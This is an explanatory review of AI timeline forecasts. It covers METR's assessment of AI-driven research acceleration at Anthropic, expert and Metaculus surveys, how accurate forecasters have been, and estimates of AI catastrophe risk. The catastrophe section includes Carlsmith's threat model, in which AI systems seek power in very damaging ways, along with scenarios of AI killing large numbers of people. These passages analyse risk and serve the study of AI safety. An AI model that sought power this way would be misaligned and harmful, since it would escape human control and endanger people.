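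The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration was not real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the comparison understates the progress of Anthropic's models.

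The result also depends on whether the data include models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, in an otherwise steady pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other factors had probably helped when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

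Outsiders can check very little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

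METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and one METR team member had declined a job offer from the company. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. These facts are reasons for caution, but they do not clearly push the estimate up or down, because a company might prefer a low figure to look safe or a high one to impress investors.

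Anthropic had been more reserved in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

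### From a doubled pace to an arrival date

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on algorithms that get more out of that compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two units to four, so algorithmic progress has to triple. Cotra allows for an increase of two to three times.

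Researchers improve algorithms by having ideas and running experiments, which also need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its past trend, research labour must rise fourfold to double the rate of progress and ninefold to triple it. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That would be like giving every researcher at Anthropic ten days to work for every calendar day. Cotra calls this very uncertain, and says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

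Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project used them to revise its forecast. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster (80% of a doubling, taken as a power, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

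| What the method extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
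| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software can keep improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The main model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

On this basis, all of them expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Assuming no such slowdown, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

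The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because several methods start from METR's report or from Anthropic's own figures, and a single mistake could make them all wrong together. The February 2027 date also comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. A measurement that surprising may mean the model is wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion about where it had failed.

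Their August method is simple, and its result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would amount to an automated coder. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That would take 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

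The present speed-up is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of fourfold, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true speed-up had been 1.2 in August, the same calculation would give a date of May 2029 instead, a year later.

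### How the forecast has moved

While members of the AI Futures Project were writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project's dates moved later again during 2025, then earlier in three steps during 2026. The table's rows use different milestones, so it shows the direction of these changes more reliably than their size.

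| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

New data explains only part of the April change. After the AI Futures Project saw several new models continue the fast trend, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the threshold for an automated coder from a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability to one year, because Opus 4.6 seemed impressive. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the estimated arrival forward by six months.

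Lifland's change in November was larger. In August, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a 10% chance of one arriving only after October 2070. Three months later, Lifland expected a more advanced system by the end of 2027. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change, so the forecast could quickly shift later again if that report turns out to be wrong.

Other readers of the report changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were now treating the fastest scenario as the expected one.

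### Why arrival could take longer

Toby Ord, whose central date for transformative AI is 2038, argued in the interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, that AI that helps to build better AI might produce only a temporary burst of progress. Companies now improve AI through a loop of thousands of researchers and AI systems, in which AI takes over programming and simple experiments first. The older worry was about one program repeatedly rewriting its own code, faster than anyone could react. Faster programming will have a limited effect if progress depends mainly on choosing the right experiments or inventing new kinds of AI. Even if AI could do the whole job, each improvement might be harder than the last. Ord still considers a runaway explosion in AI progress credible.

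METR's report came four months later and is good evidence that the loop already speeds up progress at one company. It doesn't establish whether the loop will run away, because we would expect a year at double speed both at the start of an explosion and during a burst that fades in 2028. Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the material Anthropic redacted includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

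Ord also expects growth in computing power to slow. Companies increased computing power partly by spending more and diverting chips from other uses, and neither can continue forever. Chip factories take years to build, and the supply of human writing to train on grows slowly.

The newest evidence weakens this argument as it applies to training. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the source of Anthropic's acceleration.

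How much AI must be helping depends, by Cotra's reasoning, on how much of the earlier progress came from training compute. The example above assumed half. If algorithms instead contributed three units a year and compute one, doubling the total to eight with compute's contribution unchanged would require seven units from algorithms, 2.3 times as many as before rather than three times. Labour would then have to rise a little over fivefold by Cotra's formula, rather than ninefold, not counting the extra labour needed as easy ideas run out.

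A shortage of compute could still slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need it for experiments. Cotra's formula gives experiment compute as much weight as labour. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli argues that growth in experiment compute could explain METR's results, because METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have strong reason to give them more of it. A model by Greenblatt implies that if Anthropic had expanded experiment compute at twice its usual rate, progress would have sped up 1.24 times with no extra help from AI. Assuming the effects multiply, that would leave a speed-up of about 1.6 times, instead of 2, to be explained by AI and everything else.

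Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, also came to doubt that AI helps researchers as much as they think. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji to report how much faster AI made them, and by October the figure had reached twelvefold. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and framing. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than losing its best models.

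OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its people. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speed-up of about 1.3, enough to make overall progress only 10–12% faster. The comparison is a little unfair because the question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 is far too large for that to explain easily. Forecasts that start from staff reports have the same problem.

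Google DeepMind's recovery also counts against the view that internal AI now decides the race. Its public models were well behind six months before Tadepalli wrote. By November they were competitive again, even though its reported results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on models it has not released.

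The November evidence does not refute Ord's objection that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is a benchmark result on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how well it reflects wider ability. Models improved quickly at programming and mathematics because a computer can check millions of attempts and reward the good ones. Ord says that learning to run a profitable café the same way might take 100,000 failed cafés. People also keep noticing abilities that AI lacks after it masters a benchmark, and nobody knows how many such gaps remain. The poor results METR found on judgement tasks fit this view, though they describe models as they were in late 2026.

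The uncertainty is therefore greatest after AI research becomes automated. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead fairly quickly to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines have always doubted this step, which METR did not study, because the new system would still need data from fields where information is slow to collect. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job, and thinks it might need from six months to 20 years to match senior people, depending on the work, since no number of copies can gain experience of events that have not happened yet. If AI research became fully automated in 2027, AI would still not match senior people in the slowest of those jobs when the 20-year horizon ends.

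## What do experts and forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

In spring 2026, the typical expert on a large forecasting panel expected AGI around 2050, more than 20 years later than forecasts that extend recent trends. Over the past 18 months, AI has progressed faster than almost all forecasters predicted. This is a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but the record is too short to show by how much.

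### What the expert panel predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same people about the future of AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel had 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests.

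The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals as they performed in 2025, so any later gains they make with AI's help do not raise the standard.

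The institute asked panellists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this would happen and to estimate the year. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it would happen, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was 2047.

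The headline year of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would put the overall chance at 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it passes 50% in about 2057. The same person would put the chance at less than 20% within 10 years and about a third within 20 years.

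### What a forecast of agreement measures

Each answer mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about experts, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will need five years to be convinced, should answer 2045. One who thinks colleagues are easily impressed should give a date earlier than their own forecast for AGI.

Asking this way lets the institute score the forecasts, because it can count the panel's votes even though people may never settle whether a particular system is AGI. But some panellists probably skip the part about agreement and simply say when they expect AGI. The institute itself misreported the answers to a similar question in an earlier wave. The question asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, but the report gave the answers as the probability of rapid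 progress. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed.

Answers to another question in the eighth wave suggest that forecasts depend on the wording. Panellists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture, a threshold close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Yet the median answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039.

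Part of that difference comes from comparing an average with a median. Suppose five experts put the chance of something at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The median is 10% and the average is 33%, so the same five people can seem doubtful or quite worried. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) examines such choices in surveys of AI researchers, where analysts must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves.

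The panel is slowly coming to expect larger effects. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the impact question twice, nine months apart, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one level.

### AI researchers and Metaculus

The research group AI Impacts runs a much larger survey of people who publish AI research. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Writers still quote the 2023 round most often for AGI. In that round, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. In the 2022 round, the median date was 2060. A journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, so the forecast can look much newer than it is.

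The researchers' answers were not very consistent. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice charity, notes that the median researcher gave a 25% chance of AI outperforming people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033. An AI researcher's job consists of tasks, so the second chance should be at least as high as the first. The researchers also put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, 69 years after the automation of all tasks. Some of them may have expected people to keep certain jobs, such as the priesthood, however good AI became.

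The newest round, in December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

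Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives much earlier dates for AGI. In February 2026, its forecasters put the chance at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Metaculus uses a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours points out that this definition is too strict in requiring robotics, since an AI that could do every office job would fail if it could not control a robot well enough. The definition is also too loose, because an AI could meet it without being able to pursue a long project or have an original scientific idea, and so still be unable to do most remote jobs.

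All these forecasts predate METR's findings about Anthropic in November 2026, and nobody appears to have published a large survey of arrival dates since. There is newer evidence of researchers' concern. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and asked the US government to support ways of slowing it. People chose whether to sign, so the number does not show what a typical employee thinks. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold whether they expected AGI in 2028 or 2045.

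### Why the dates are decades apart

The table compares the main forecasts. The LEAP dates assume that most of the panel agrees before 2100.

| Who | When asked | What has to arrive | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | – | 2027 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 2029 | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Agreement that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | – | 2047 |
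| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2039 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI better than people at every task | Early 2030s | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of all occupations | – | 2116 |

Differing definitions explain much of the variation in forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes what AI can do from whether organisations use it and whether it transforms society. For example, an AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its data centre years before an affordable product could replace accountants and lawyers everywhere. Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition is fixed, wording the question differently can shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years.

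The Metaculus median is 17 years earlier than LEAP's, even though the Metaculus question includes robotics and LEAP's excludes physical work. Robotics therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. Without that condition, Metaculus forecasters would presumably name an even earlier date, which would widen the gap.

Forecasts differ greatly depending on who makes them. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030, using the same definition. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, and people who choose to study AI may already have been inclined to think it important. Researchers are divided in the same way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*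 (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but their careers and shares also depend on progress.

Forecasts also depend on when they are made. Lifland shortened his timeline by several years after METR's report, and some LEAP panellists might do the same if the institute asked them again now.

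These explanations do not account for all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, while the median LEAP answers imply only about a 20% chance that AI will meet a lower standard by 2039. Cost, commercial release and the panel's reluctance to agree would have to add well over a decade to explain this gap. The two groups more likely expect AI to improve at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

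### How the forecasts have scored

Todd's review, published in October 2026, compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some results from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute are below.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
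|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
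| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the expert forecast for programming, from a round of its panel survey in November and December 2025. AI had therefore passed the experts' prediction for 2026 at about the time they made it.

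Todd, who made formal forecasts as a LEAP panellist, gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. Todd had also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be closer to doing well than it appears.

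Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. Other benchmark forecasts were also more accurate than those in the table. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7%. Its respondents were less accurate on a computer-use test, where they expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%, and least accurate on a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These errors were smaller than Todd's examples suggest, but the larger ones were again underestimates.

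The ranking of the groups is also less certain than the general finding. LEAP panellists predicted when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters said 2028, which was closer to the fast trend than the experts' forecast of 2030. They also gave an earlier date than the experts for AGI.

Company leaders' predictions score much worse under a different rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small public tally, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure, while Todd treats it as a small error. Todd says it would have been reasonable to assume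 that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably among the most exaggerated.

Forecasts checked over longer periods have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers with events about seven years later. Across 32 milestones, it judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Since then, however, AI revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected.

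### What 18 months can show about 20 years

A short track record is useful if forecasting skill lasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a tournament on world politics, and research they cite suggests that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. But that skill was measured on many separate questions that were answered fairly soon. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the usual ways to identify good forecasters are to wait several months for results or to ask 100 or more questions that will soon have answers.

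Todd's questions are fewer and closely connected. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all rose partly because the same models improved. Someone who correctly guessed that the fast trend would continue would have done well on most of the questions, so the results are closer to a single guess than to a series of independent tests.

Even when a forecast's error is measured perfectly, the right correction can vary widely depending on how fast progress continues. For example, a forecaster might expect AGI in 24 years, and AI might then make three years' worth of the expected progress in the next 18 months. That record is consistent with very different arrival dates. If progress returns to the expected speed, AGI will arrive after 22.5 years, 18 months early. If progress stays twice as fast, AGI will arrive after 12 years.

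The same problem affects company leaders, who in January 2025 expected AGI in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. By Todd's rule, a six-month prediction was up to a year late, which means it took up to three times as long as predicted. If leaders' predictions are always up to a year late, AGI should arrive by 2031. If AGI takes up to three times as long as they predict, the latest date is 2040, which is beyond the 10-year horizon.

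A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now. Researchers brought their median forward 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus median fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in February 2026. These large moves in one direction suggest that many people were slow to respond to evidence. But both Metaculus dates moved two years later in the year to February 2026, so we can't safely assume the next revision will be earlier.

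The weight to give forecasters' record also depends on which threshold they are predicting. They have underestimated AI test scores, which is good evidence that AI will be able to do AI research sooner than the surveys imply. This is weaker evidence about when AI will reach a threshold that depends on cheap products, robots or widespread use, because forecasters have so far been right to expect little effect on jobs. The 18-month record therefore suggests that LEAP's median is too late, but it does not show that AGI as LEAP defines it will arrive in 2027.

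### Gaps in the methods

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The central estimates from markets and computing-power models fall in the 2030s. Forecasts from all the methods have moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the case for an earlier arrival. But the agreement adds only some support, because the people behind each method use the same AI products and read each other's forecasts.

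The most basic gap is that forecasts of AGI have not yet been tested against an outcome. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. AGI will arrive at most once, so even a perfect record of forecasting AI test scores would not show whether forecasters can predict AGI from those scores.

The measurements are also poor. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because AI models score close to the maximum, and the models may have seen the questions in training. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026. Few outsiders have tested the most influential models of AI progress, and Sarma and colleagues want people independent of the AI companies to do so. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review, and the researchers then checked and revised it.

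AI may also be able to help with forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows how well they do on less ordinary questions, including what would happen if another event occurred first. When AGI will arrive is far from an ordinary question, so these systems do not yet provide a better answer than the surveys.

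### Do predictions of AGI serve fundraising?

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of AGI help companies raise money because of how venture capital works. Venture capitalists back companies that have no profits yet, so a founder needs a convincing story about the future, and the story lasts longer if the technology is vague. Investors can see when a promised drug fails, but a company that promises AGI can redefine the term or say that it needs more computing power. The prospect of a huge and imminent change also makes investors afraid of missing out.

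This is a good reason to distrust a chief executive's date, but it does not show that the date is wrong, since companies would also want to publicise real progress. Superforecasters and academics have much less to gain from investors' enthusiasm, and they underestimated recent progress. Revenue is evidence too, because customers pay for what AI does today. Todd notes that *AI 2027*, widely regarded as an extreme scenario, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

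The critique is stronger against longer-range predictions. Anyone can soon check a prediction about next year's test scores or revenue, and some leaders' predictions have proved false. But a promise that AGI will transform civilisation within 20 years can attract money throughout the 2030s before anyone can show that it was wrong.

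## How likely is an AI catastrophe within 10 years and within 20?

In mid-2026, the median expert on a large panel gave AI a 1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if it progresses slowly and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. Drawing a straight line between the panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives very roughly 0.4–2% within 10 years and 1–4% within 20. Other estimates of comparable disasters range from almost zero to near certainty. People disagree partly about when advanced AI will arrive, but more about how dangerous it would be.

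### From arrival dates to a probability

To turn a timeline into a risk, we multiply the chance that AI arrives in each period by the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if it arrives then. Adding up every period to the horizon *H* gives the total:

risk by *H* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the chance of arrival in the first period, *c*₁ is the conditional risk for that period, and the last period ends at *H*. *p*₁ and *c*₁ have to refer to the same threshold. If the chance is for a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 but the risk is from a far stronger system, their product is meaningless.

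Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecaster A gives advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving in the first decade and a 15% chance in the second, while forecaster B gives 20% and 25%. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it arrives in the first decade and 6% if it arrives in the second. A's estimate of the risk by year 10 is then 60% × 10% = 6%. The second decade adds 15% × 6% = 0.9%, for a total of 6.9% by year 20. B's estimates are 2% by year 10 and 3.5% by year 20.

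A and B agree about how dangerous advanced AI is, but A's 10-year risk is three times B's. The first decade accounts for 87% of A's 20-year risk and 57% of B's. B should therefore expect more of the danger in the first decade than in the second, even though B thinks advanced AI is more likely to arrive in the second.

The basic formula omits state risk, which here means the chance that weaker AI causes a catastrophe before stronger AI arrives. It also assumes that any harm from stronger AI happens as soon as it arrives. The table changes one of these simplifications at a time and treats arrival as equally likely in each year within a decade.

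| Version of the example | A, by year 10 | A, by year 20 | B, by year 10 | B, by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 6% | 6.9% | 2% | 3.5% |
| With a state risk of 0.1% a year before arrival | 6.7% | 7.9% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| With five years between arrival and harm | 3% | 6.45% | 1% | 2.75% |

State risk adds more to B's total because B's expected wait is longer. The five-year lag halves both 10-year figures, since AI that arrives after year 5 does its damage after year 10. The lag changes the 20-year figures much less.

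The right lag to assume depends on the danger. An AI that attacks computer networks could do harm within days, while the gradual loss of human influence can happen only after AI spreads through the economy. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that AGI could spread quickly because it could integrate itself into a company's systems. Regulation accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years.

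The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying probabilities in the same way, as Rose Hadshar describes in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 companies could affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically. He then gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to use it, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in very damaging ways, for example by causing over $1 trillion of harm. Multiplying all four gives a risk of about 14%. If we assume companies can affordably build such AI, the other three give a risk of about 21%.

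### Is a later arrival safer?

The example assumes that AI is safer if it arrives later, since the conditional risk falls from 10% to 6%. Researchers would have longer to learn how to control AI, and governments would have longer to prepare. Takeoff might also be slower. A participant in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, argued that if AI improves smoothly, the strongest system will have many rivals that are nearly as capable. Those rivals could have good reason to stop it from doing things like breaking into military computers. Another participant started from a 35% risk of catastrophe and added 10 percentage points for shorter timelines.

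Advanced AI could be more dangerous if it arrives later. Current models learn a great deal from human writing, and one sceptic in the study expected AI to absorb human values from it. That protection would be weaker if developers had moved by the 2040s to a design that learned mostly by trial and error. More groups could also build dangerous systems, because chips would be cheaper and the methods better known. A participant who was worried about AI pointed out that a careful developer's system might not help, since an AI that is safe because it can do very little can't stop an unsafe one.

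If the conditional risk rose to 14% in the second decade instead of falling to 6%, A's 20-year risk would be 8.1% and B's 5.5%. Almost two-thirds of B's risk would then come in the second decade, so B should care a lot about whether the conditional risk rises or falls.

Even well-informed people disagree about whether very fast economic growth would signal a higher or lower risk of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought it would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

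### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about disasters in the ninth wave of the survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

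Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For someone with the median expert's views, that means about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Spreading the other half of the probability that it happens evenly over the remaining years to 2050 gives roughly 33% by the end of the 10-year horizon and 54% by the end of the 20-year one. The threshold for the event is low, though, and a single airliner crash could meet it.

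The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, over 800 million people at today's population. It asked for separate forecasts for two levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

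| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, very capable AI has arrived by 2030, but experts still place half of the century's risk after 2050. A single dangerous transition soon after arrival would not produce that pattern, so they must expect either a long lag before catastrophe or a state risk that continues for decades while people live alongside powerful AI. Drawing a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 estimates may still understate the risk by 2036, because it spreads the risk evenly over those years when the danger may be concentrated just after arrival.

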